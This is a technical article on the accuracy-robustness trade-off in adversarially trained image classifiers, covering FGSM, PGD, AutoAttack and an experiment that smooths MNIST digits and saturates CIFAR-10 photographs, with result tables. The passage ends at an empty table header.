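# The accuracy-robustness trade-off in image classifiers: evidence from smoothed and binarised MNIST and CIFAR-10

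## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. Researchers have known since about 2013 that small changes to those pixels, often too small to notice by eye, can make an accurate classifier mislabel most pictures. The altered pictures are called adversarial examples. The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples instead of ordinary pictures. This gives some protection, but the resulting classifier usually makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures, an effect known as the accuracy-robustness trade-off. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training barely reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs,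 it reduces that accuracy by several percentage points and gives much weaker protection.

### An adversarial example

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a human eye.

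The pattern of ups and downs is what does the damage. A network's loss L is a number that grows as its output gets further from the correct label, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows, pixel by pixel, whether brightening or darkening would raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues kept only the sign of each gradient entry and moved every pixel by a fixed amount ε in that direction:

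x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the parameters of the network. They called this the fast gradient sign method.

They explain with simple arithmetic why such small changes are enough. Suppose a weighted sum of n pixel values has weights of average size m. If an attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of values even when ε is fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96m, as much as moving one value of average weight by 96 times its full range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

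### Budgets and accuracies

The perturbation budget ε limits how much an attacker can change an image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change δ by its largest entry in absolute value, the limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by up to eight brightness steps out of 255. Some studies instead use the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of δ. A budget makes sense only if it is too small to alter what the picture shows. With an ℓ∞ budget above 0.5, for instance, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

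Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy strictly, as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

The Bayes classifier is the one with the lowest possible error on clean data for a given distribution of images and labels. It need not be robust. Suppose a picture consisted of a single pixel, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and counted as "light" above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The Bayes classifier cuts at 0.5 and never errs. With ε = 0.1 an attacker can push any value between 0.4 and 0.6 across the cut, so its robust accuracy is only 80%. (In this toy case the altered pixel really does belong to the other class, but the scoring keeps the original label. On real images researchers choose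 ε so that this should not happen.)

### Adversarial training and one step of PGD

Standard training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over unaltered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause there:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

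The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training against that attack. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient-sign move in small steps of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. Their CIFAR-10 settings, on the file scale of 0 to 255, were a budget of 8 and a step of 2. A pixel with the value 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and the attack starts it at a random point in that range, say 107. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, the step raises the value to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. If the gradient is negative, the step lowers the value to 105. The attack updates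 all 3,072 values at once, then computes a new gradient at the new image, because a change that previously raised the loss may no longer do so.

Seven such steps produce one attacked image for CIFAR-10 training. MNIST training used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. The training program then updates the network's weights on the attacked images and repeats the process with new attacks, since the old ones may be less effective against the updated network.

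Danskin's theorem supports this last step by showing that, for smooth losses, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD finds only local maxima, so the justification is partly empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

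### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is too hard to compute exactly for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable at that image, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is robust there, because a better attack might have succeeded. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. For example, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% against the one-step gradient-sign attack, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random restarts. Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the budget, is a lower bound and often falls well short of the true value.

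The error can be very large. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has since become the usual test. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

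PGD can overestimate robust accuracy partly because a very confident network's loss gradient can round to zero, which leaves the attack without a direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 model still classified 79.67% of images correctly under the version of PGD that uses the usual loss, but only 40.22% under the full set of attacks. The robust accuracies below also depend on the attacks used to measure them, and those from before 2020 deserve some extra suspicion.

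### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are the digits 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes include aeroplanes, cats and lorries.

The histogram of pixel values matters as much for robustness as any of this. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) plotted it for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. Most MNIST values are near 0 (background) or 1 (ink), while CIFAR-10 values are spread over the whole range. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that MNIST images are "essentially binary".

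Further figures from Ding and colleagues let us quantify the contrast. A pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, whereas a pixel more than ε from both ends can move the full budget either way. On a logarithmic scale from 0 (every pixel is at an end) to 1 (every pixel has full room on both sides), the average MNIST test image scores about 0.08 and the average CIFAR-10 image about 0.97. Part of the difference is due to MNIST's larger budget, since fewer pixels have room to move by 0.3 in both directions than by 0.03.

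Near-binary pixels permit a simple defence. With ε = 0.3, a background pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and an ink pixel can fall no lower than 0.7, so thresholding at 0.5 undoes the attack completely. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training had produced something close to this in their robust MNIST network. The first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and those three only thresholded the image. When they built these features in by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the network on every test image. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had more success with a thresholding layer at the smaller budget of 0.1. No comparable defence is available on CIFAR-10, where two neighbouring shades can differ by less than the budget.

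### The puzzle as it stood in 2018

The main results of Mądry and colleagues, each against the strongest attack they tried on the network directly, were these:

| Dataset | Budget ε | Standard training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

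Without adversarial training, accuracy falls to 3.5% under PGD on CIFAR-10 and to 6.4% under a single gradient-sign step on MNIST. Adversarial training therefore makes networks much more robust on both datasets. But after adversarial training, the MNIST network has almost twice the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network, even though the attacker's budget is more than nine times as large. The standard networks' clean accuracies differ by only four points, so they give no reason to expect such a large gap.

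Weak attacks do not explain the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 either. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the public versions of the two models, robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no known method exceeded 50% on CIFAR-10 even against a mild attacker. Scores have risen a good deal since, but the most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, and the latter is still below the figure reached on MNIST in 2017 at a far larger perturbation budget.

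### Two meanings of "trade-off"

Writers use "trade-off" for two different quantities. The first is the drop in clean accuracy when adversarial training replaces standard training, which in the table is 0.4 points for MNIST and 7.9 for CIFAR-10. The second is the clean-robust gap, an adversarially trained model's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy, which is 9.5 points for MNIST and 41.5 for CIFAR-10.

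The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training and the gap between clean and robust accuracy can move in opposite directions. Mądry and colleagues also trained a narrower network on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 92.7% after standard training and 79.4% after adversarial training, a drop of 13.3 points. Its robust accuracy after adversarial training was 43.7%, a clean-robust gap of 35.7 points. The network in the table is ten times wider, and its drop is 5.4 points smaller but its gap is 5.8 points larger. The trade-off is therefore better by the first measure and worse by the second. In the extreme case, a classifier that outputs "cat" for every image has no clean-robust gap, since no attack can change its output, but its clean accuracy is 10%.

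*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits robust error into natural error, the mistakes on clean images, and boundary error, which counts images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within the allowed perturbation distance of its decision boundary. Boundary error is the gap between clean and robust accuracy. This sum does not show how much clean accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because measuring that loss requires a second model for comparison, and Bunzel complains that robustness papers almost never report one.

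The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set but only 47% on the test set, a gap of about 50 percentage points. On MNIST they found a small gap.

### The competing explanations

Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for the trade-off, and several could be true together. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that standard classifiers get part of their accuracy from patterns that predict the label weakly and that a small perturbation can reverse, so a robust classifier has to do without them. Schmidt and colleagues attributed the trade-off to too little data, arguing that robust learning can need far more training images than accurate learning does.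 Mądry and colleagues attributed it to models that are too simple, because a boundary that stays at least ε from every image has to be more complex than one that only separates the images. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) have since proved for two-class problems that sufficiently complex classifiers can be robust while staying within a bounded distance of the Bayes classifier.

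Another possible explanation is that the classes lie so close together that an attacker can turn an image of one class into an image of another, though *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes this for the usual benchmarks. A third is geometric. In high-dimensional spaces, most points can lie near any boundary that divides the space into sizeable classes, a result Ding and colleagues worked out for uniformly distributed data. The last explanation is a mismatch between the budget and the pixel scale. A change of 0.3 cannot turn ink into background, whereas 8/255 may be enough to wipe out the faint shading on which a photograph's label depends. Ding and colleagues found some support for this idea when they altered only the pixel values of the two datasets, keeping the pictures recognisable, and robust accuracy changed by tens of points.

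## Smoothing MNIST and binarising CIFAR-10: the experiment and its results

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in subject, size, colour and pixel values, so comparing them cannot show which difference makes CIFAR-10 so much harder to defend. Ding and colleagues, who presented their experiment at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019, changed only the pixel values. They blurred the edges of the MNIST digits, which gave them more of the intermediate greys found in photographs. They pushed the colour values of the CIFAR-10 photographs towards 0 and 1, which made them more like MNIST. Then they trained new networks on every version and measured clean and robust accuracy.

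The design is based on the mathematical observation that the lowest possible clean error stays the same under any alteration T that never turns two different images into the same one. Such an alteration has an inverse T⁻¹, so if h is the Bayes classifier for the original images, applying T⁻¹ and then h produces exactly as many mistakes on the altered images as h made on the originals. The Bayes classifier's robust accuracy can still change completely, because T may move images towards or away from the boundary between two classes while the attacker's budget stays fixed. This reasoning applies to ideal classifiers, but real networks learn from a limited number of images, so an experiment was needed to show whether their clean accuracy also stays the same.

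### Smoothing MNIST

Smoothing takes two steps. An average filter of size s computes, for each pixel, the mean of the s × s block of pixels around it. Each pixel then takes whichever is brighter, its old value or that mean:

x̃⁽ˢ⁾ = max( x, Aₛ(x) )

Here x is the original image, Aₛ is the average filter, and the maximum applies pixel by pixel.

When s = 3, a background pixel (value 0) right beside a thick vertical stroke of ink (value 1) has three ink pixels among the nine in its block, so it brightens from 0 to the block's mean of 1/3. An ink pixel on the edge of the same stroke has a block mean of 2/3, but it keeps its value of 1 because that is brighter. Smoothing therefore leaves the strokes intact and surrounds them with a grey halo, which widens as s grows. Ding and colleagues used values of s from 2 to 8. At s = 8, the halo extends about four pixels from the stroke, in an image only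 28 pixels wide.

They also made a binarised MNIST by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. This is a much smaller change, since the original digits have only a few grey pixels along their edges.

### Saturating CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 the alteration is a formula that acts on each colour value separately:

x̂⁽ᵖ⁾ = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

The term 2x − 1 rescales a value so that the middle of the range becomes 0 and the two ends become −1 and 1. Raising its size to the power 2/p pushes it outwards if the saturation level p is above 2 and inwards if p is below 2. The sign keeps it on its original side of the middle, and the remaining operations return it to the scale from 0 to 1. At p = 2 the power is 1 and nothing changes. As p grows the power approaches 0, and any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so at p = ∞ every value becomes exactly 0 or 1. A few sample values, worked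 out from the formula, show the effect:

| Original value | p = 1 | p = 4 | p = 16 | p = ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |

Values near the middle move the most. At p = 16, the gap between 0.45 and 0.60 grows from 0.15 to 0.78, while the gap between 0.60 and 0.90, both above the middle, shrinks from 0.30 to 0.08. High saturation thus exaggerates the difference between dark and light shades and compresses the differences within each group.

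At any finite p, the opposite power undoes the alteration, so in principle the picture loses no information and the argument about the Bayes classifier applies. Full binarisation, however, cannot be undone, because it reduces the 256 possible levels of each colour value to two. Since a pixel has three colour values, it can then show only eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta.

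Ding and colleagues call these alterations "semantic-lossless", meaning that the picture still shows the same thing, and they gave every altered image its original label. They support this assumption with sample pictures rather than a test on human viewers. It is easy to accept for a digit with a grey halo, but less certain for a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a cat in eight colours. The accuracy of standard training on such photographs, reported below, gives some reason to doubt it.

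### A new network for every version

For each version of a dataset, Ding and colleagues altered the training and test images in the same way. They trained one network on the altered training images with standard training and another with adversarial training, then tested both on the altered test images. They trained 46 networks in total, two for each of the nine versions of MNIST and fourteen versions of CIFAR-10. The attacker's budget was the same for all versions of a given dataset.

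Networks classify saturated photographs much more accurately when they have been trained on them. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied the same saturation formula to CIFAR-10, but they trained their networks on the original photographs and altered only the test images. At p = 16, their standard network correctly labelled only 48.3% of the images it had labelled correctly before the alteration. The standard network that Ding and colleagues trained at p = 16 correctly labelled 92.9% of all test images. The two groups used different networks, but that can hardly account for such a large difference.

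The experiment saturates each picture before the attacker changes it, so it also isn't a test of preprocessing as a defence. In a preprocessing defence, the attacker alters the original picture and the classifier then tries to clean it up, for instance by rounding every pixel. In this experiment, the attacker can lower a colour value that saturation has moved to 1 back down to 0.969 under the CIFAR-10 budget, and the network has to classify the altered picture.

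### Networks, training and attacks

For MNIST, Ding and colleagues used LeNet5, the same small network that Mądry and colleagues had used, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters followed by a layer of 1,024 units. They trained it for 100,000 steps on batches of 50 images, or about 83 passes through the training set. For CIFAR-10 they used WideResNet-28-4, which has 28 layers and four times as many filters per layer as the basic design. They trained it for 80,000 steps on batches of 128, or about 205 passes, and the network rescaled each image to zero mean and unit variance before the first layer. In their first experiment they tried other training settings by hand, found no improvement, and kept the same settings for every version.

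Ding and colleagues used PGD for both training and testing, with the step sizes and budgets of Mądry and colleagues (0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10). The test attack took 40 steps on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it took 10 steps, three more than in training.

On the unaltered datasets, the robust accuracies are close to those Mądry and colleagues reported earlier. On CIFAR-10 the figure is 43.2%, against 45.8% for their wider network. On MNIST it is 95.1%, against 93.2% under an attack with the same number of steps.

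These robust accuracies are fairly loose upper bounds because the attacks were short. When Mądry and colleagues lengthened their CIFAR-10 attack from 7 to 20 steps, robust accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. Croce and Hein later found that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network still classified 90.57% of images correctly under an improved version of PGD, but 88.56% under Square Attack. Ding and colleagues chose PGD because it was the strongest attack in their own trials, but a modern evaluation would probably give figures a few points lower. That would not matter much for changes of 12 or 36 points unless PGD missed far more adversarial examples on some versions of the datasets than on others.

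They also give a single figure for each network, with no error bars. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points from the sampling of images alone, and different training runs add more variation, so differences of less than a point deserve little weight.

### Results on MNIST

The table shows selected versions and both measures of the trade-off, in percentage points, computed from the published accuracies. One measure is the drop in clean accuracy from standard to adversarial training.

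| MNIST version | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy cost | Clean-robust gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Smoothed, s = 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Smoothed, s = 4 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 90.3% | 0.3 | 8.5 |
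| Smoothed, s = 6 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 87.6% | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| Smoothed, s = 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 1.1 | 14.8 |

With standard training, clean accuracy barely changes, staying between 98.5% and 99.3% on all nine versions. Robust accuracy falls with every increase in smoothing, from 98.1% on binarised digits to 83.1% at size 8, the heaviest smoothing. The share of test images that the network misclassifies, either under attack or already without one, therefore rises about ninefold, from 1.9% to 16.9%.

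A wider clean-robust gap accounts for nearly all of the fall in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy equals standard accuracy minus the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training minus the clean-robust gap. It falls by 12.0 points between the original digits and those smoothed at size 8. Lower standard accuracy accounts for 0.3 points, a larger drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training for 1.0, and a wider gap for the remaining 10.7. The adversarially trained network still classifies unperturbed smoothed digits well.

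The apparent gain in clean accuracy from adversarial training on binarised digits looks like a quirk of one training run. Ding and colleagues also trained LeNet5 at half and double width, and with standard training these networks reached 99.2% and 99.4% on binarised digits. The default network, between them in size, reached 98.5% and was the only one of the three that failed to fit its training images perfectly. Adversarial training probably has no effect on clean accuracy here.

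For binarised MNIST, the evidence of robustness is stronger than a failed attack. Ding and colleagues trained a separate, smaller network with a method by Wong and Kolter that proves a limit on what any attack within the budget can do. Its clean accuracy was 97.65%, and its certified accuracy at the same budget of 0.3 was 97.0%. The same method certified only 62.3% on the original digits. The proof covers the smaller network and not the LeNet5 in the table, but it shows that near-perfect robustness on binarised digits is possible and not just the result of a weak attack. The 62.3% is harder to interpret because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy.

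### Results on CIFAR-10

Saturation has a larger effect on CIFAR-10, and the two measures of the trade-off part ways:

| Saturation level p | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust (ε = 8/255) | Accuracy cost | Clean-robust gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 16.3 | 44.5 |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 9.6 | 42.2 |
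| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 11.6 | 31.2 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 13.4 | 16.4 |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 12.9 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| ∞ (binarised) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Robust accuracy rises from 43.2% on the original photographs to 79.4% at p = 16, with most of the increase between p = 3 and p = 8. Beyond p = 16 it hardly changes, ending at 79.7%. Below p = 2, where the formula moves colour values towards the middle of the range, robust accuracy falls to 33.0%. Standard accuracy changes by only about two percentage points between p = 1 and p = 16, so these datasets are about equally difficult for ordinary classification.

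The trade-off on CIFAR-10 has almost vanished at p = 16 if it is measured by the clean-robust gap, which shrinks from 42.2 points to 0.5. But it has become worse if it is measured by how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy compared with standard training. That difference grows from 9.6 points on the original photographs to 13.0 at p = 16, because the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network drops by 5.5 points and that of the standard network by only 2.1. However, adversarial training also provides far more robustness at p = 16 than on the originals.

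At full binarisation (p = ∞), adversarial training no longer reduces clean accuracy, but only because the standard network has become less accurate. Between p = 16 and p = ∞, the standard network's clean accuracy falls from 92.9% to 80.3%, while the adversarially trained network's stays the same to within a few tenths of a point.

Standard training has an error rate of 19.7% on binarised CIFAR-10, almost four times the 5.0% on the original images. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) nevertheless describes the models as retaining their standard accuracy on both datasets. This is right for MNIST, but for CIFAR-10 it is a fair description only up to p = 16.

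Ding and colleagues note the drop at high saturation and call it a likely result of "information loss". The full results complicate that explanation a little. The standard network labels 99.9% of the binarised training photographs correctly, so it can tell those apart, and its errors come on photographs it has not seen. Its test accuracy also depends on its size. A network with a quarter as many filters per layer reaches 76.3% on binarised photographs, and one with a sixteenth as many reaches 70.6%. The 80.3% figure is therefore specific to this network and its 50,000 binarised training photographs, and it doesn't show how much information the eight-colour pictures still contain. A larger network or training set might do better. Still, the argument that the task remains the same is strongest up to about p = 16, where standard accuracy supports it, and most of the rise in robust accuracy has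 happened by then.

The experiment supports comparisons within each dataset, where the attack budget, network and training settings stay fixed and only the pixel values differ. Comparisons between the two tables need more caution. Heavily smoothed MNIST and heavily saturated CIFAR-10 have similar robust accuracies, 83.1% and 79.4%, whereas the original datasets were 52 points apart. This does not show that the altered datasets are equally hard to defend, because the MNIST attacker may still change each pixel value by almost ten times as much.

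### Robustness with respect to predictions

A classifier can have low robust accuracy because attacks change its predictions or because it misclassifies the unaltered images. To separate these causes, Ding and colleagues also measured what they call robustness with respect to predictions. This is the share of images on which an attacker fails to change the label the network gave the unaltered image, whether or not that label was correct. If a network labels a dog as a cat and the attacker cannot change that label, the image counts towards this score but not towards robust accuracy.

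On MNIST the new measure is almost the same as robust accuracy, because the networks misclassify so few unattacked images. At smoothing size 8 it is 83.3%, compared with a robust accuracy of 83.1%. Robust accuracy therefore falls with smoothing because more attacks succeed, not because the networks make more errors on unattacked images.

On CIFAR-10 the two scores are just as close on the original photographs, at 43.6% and 43.2%. By p = 16 they have diverged to 98.4% and 79.4%. At p = ∞ the attack leaves the network's prediction unchanged on 99.2% of images, while robust accuracy is 79.7%. Almost all the remaining errors on binarised photographs would therefore occur without an attack.

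These scores and the clean accuracies allow a rough count of what happened to the 10,000 test images. The count assumes that the two attacks work equally well on images the network labels correctly, where they have the same target.

| Saturation level p | Right, and attack fails | Right, but attack succeeds | Wrong, and attack fails to change the label | Wrong, and attack changes the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
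| 2 (original) | 4,320 | 4,220 | 40 | 1,420 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 1,640 | 470 | 1,490 |
| 8 | 7,810 | 230 | 1,570 | 390 |
| 16 | 7,940 | 50 | 1,900 | 110 |
| ∞ (binarised) | 7,970 | 30 | 1,950 | 50 |

On the original CIFAR-10 images, the attacker can change about half of the network's correct predictions and nearly all of its wrong ones. This makes sense if misclassified images mostly lie near the decision boundary, where a small perturbation is enough to change the prediction. On the binarised images, the attacker can change almost no predictions, and the wrong ones are nearly as stable as the correct ones.

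Stability is of little use without accuracy, but the saturated networks also have a clean accuracy of 80%. Any large further gain in robust accuracy on these versions would have to come from better classification rather than better resistance to attack.

### Why clean accuracy settles near 80%

At saturation levels of p = 4 and above, the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network stays between 79.5% and 80.4%. Standard training on fully binarised photographs gives almost the same accuracy, 80.3%. Ding and colleagues do not comment on the match, but it suggests something about what adversarial training does to these photographs.

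The photographs at p = 16 still contain shading, and the standard network makes good use of it, scoring 92.9% on them and only 80.3% on photographs without shading. But the differences that make up the shading are now very small. Colour values of 0.6 and 0.7 in an original photograph become 0.909 and 0.946, and an attacker who may move each by 0.031 can make them identical. It is much harder to disguise whether a value lies above or below the middle of the range. The adversarially trained network may therefore have learned to rely on little else. If so, it treats a saturated photograph much like a binarised one, and its accuracy should be close to what a network can achieve on binarised photographs. The 13.0 points of accuracy lost at p = 16 would then be roughly what a network gains from the shading that adversarial training has taught this one to ignore.

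Results for smaller networks fit this fairly well. A network with a quarter as many filters per layer has a clean accuracy between 75.8% and 76.6% after adversarial training from p = 8 onwards, and 76.3% after standard training on binarised photographs. Both figures are about four points lower than for the larger network, so the match at 80% is unlikely to be a coincidence. The smallest network fits less well. Its clean accuracy after adversarial training rises unevenly from 63.7% at p = 4 to 69.7% at p = ∞, where standard training gives 70.6%, so at moderate saturation it does worse than the same network given standard training on binarised photographs.

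Zhang and Zhu's experiment offers some independent support from networks trained on ordinary photographs. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 photographs that were almost fully binarised (p = 1024), scoring each network only on images it had labelled correctly in their original form. The standard network got 31.1% right, while a network adversarially trained at a budget of 8/255 got 64.6% right. To check whether lower clean accuracy explained the gap, they also trained a network on unattacked images but left it underfitted, so that its clean accuracy was about the same as the adversarially trained network's. It got only 26.1% right. The adversarially trained network's advantage did not extend to every alteration. At p = 0.25, which turns most colour values into nearly uniform grey, it got 26.1% right, against 27.4% for the standard network.

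Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarially trained networks depend more on shapes and contours, which saturation mostly preserves, and less on fine texture, which it removes. This agrees with the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that survive binarising. But the idea has limits on ordinary photographs, because their adversarially trained network still misclassified more than a third of the images it had got right before saturation. The larger table also shows these limits at p = 2, where the adversarially trained network reaches 85.4% clean accuracy but only 43.2% robust accuracy. That clean accuracy is five points higher than any network in the experiment achieved on binarised photographs, so the network must make some use of shading.

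A simple, direct test would be to show fully binarised versions of the same test photographs to the network that was adversarially trained at p = 16, and count how many of its labels change. If the inference is right, very few would. Neither group reports such a test, so the explanation for the 80% is plausible given the accuracies but not established.

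## What the experimenters ruled out, and the limits of their tests

Saturation leaves an attacker less room to change the colour values and moves photographs of different classes further apart. Either effect might explain why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 43.2% to 79.4%. Ding and colleagues tested both. They rejected the reduced room as a cause and found that the distance between classes cannot be the whole explanation. They also tested whether larger networks or more training images would help on the versions that are hard to defend, but those results are harder to interpret.

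### Room to perturb

A colour value at 0 or 1 has a permitted range only ε wide, half that of a value far from both ends. Ding and colleagues multiplied these widths together over all d values in an image to get the volume of the box that an attacker can search:

Vol(x, ε) = ∏ᵢ ( min(xᵢ + ε, 1) − max(xᵢ − ε, 0) )

If each of an image's d values can change by up to ε while staying between 0 and 1, the images reachable from one whose values all lie at least ε from both ends fill a volume of (2ε)ᵈ. For an image at a corner of the cube, where every value is 0 or 1, that volume is εᵈ, which is smaller by a factor of 2ᵈ. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, and 2ᵈ has 925 digits.

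If this loss of room protected the saturated photographs, an attacker allowed to push pixel values below 0 or above 1 should do far better on them. Ding and colleagues tested this by running PGD with and without those limits, at the same ε. The table shows how many times the volume halves relative to the original photographs.

| Saturation level p | Halvings of the volume | Robust accuracy, values kept within 0 to 1 | Robust accuracy, values free to leave 0 to 1 |
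| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (original) | 0 | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 123 | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 303 | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| ∞ (binarised) | 2,988 | 79.7% | 79.4% |

The extra room made almost no difference. The volumes also fit the hypothesis badly, because about 90% of the halvings come after p = 16, where robust accuracy has already levelled off.

On MNIST, the only clear effect was on binarised digits, where robust accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.1%. The error under attack roughly doubled, but robust accuracy was still higher than the 95.1% for the original digits. On digits smoothed at size 4, robust accuracy rose from 90.3% to 90.6%. This cannot be a real gain, because an attacker with more room can still make every change that was possible before. PGD must have missed some adversarial examples, so differences of this size mean little.

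Volume is probably the wrong measure, because it reflects every direction in which an image can move, while an attack needs only one that works. Ding and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial examples lie in particular directions from an image rather than in small pockets scattered around it.

The experimenters describe no retraining for the test with the larger box, so the networks had presumably been trained on attacks that kept pixel values between 0 and 1. The smaller box might still have made training easier. But the trained networks also withstood PGD in the larger box, so their robustness does not depend on confining the attacker to the smaller one.

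### Distance between classes

To measure how far apart the classes are, Ding and colleagues took each image, found the nearest 10% of images from other classes, and averaged its ℓ2 distance to them. For each class, they averaged the lowest 10% of these values to focus on the images closest to other classes, then averaged the results over the ten classes. They used ℓ2 even though the attacks have an ℓ∞ budget, because the ℓ∞ distance is about the same for every pair of images, since two images nearly always differ by close to 1 in at least one pixel.

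Dataset versions with larger distances between classes generally had higher robust accuracy. The original MNIST was an exception, with a smaller distance than digits smoothed at size 2 but slightly higher robust accuracy.

A correlation like this could arise because saturation and smoothing change many things at once, so Ding and colleagues also compared datasets with equal distances. They shrank the contrast of the original and binarised digits with the formula α(x − 0.5) + 0.5, which pulls every pixel towards mid-grey and multiplies all distances by α. They chose α so that the result matched the smoothed digits:

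| Distance between classes | Smoothed digits (size) | Original digits, rescaled | Binarised digits, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
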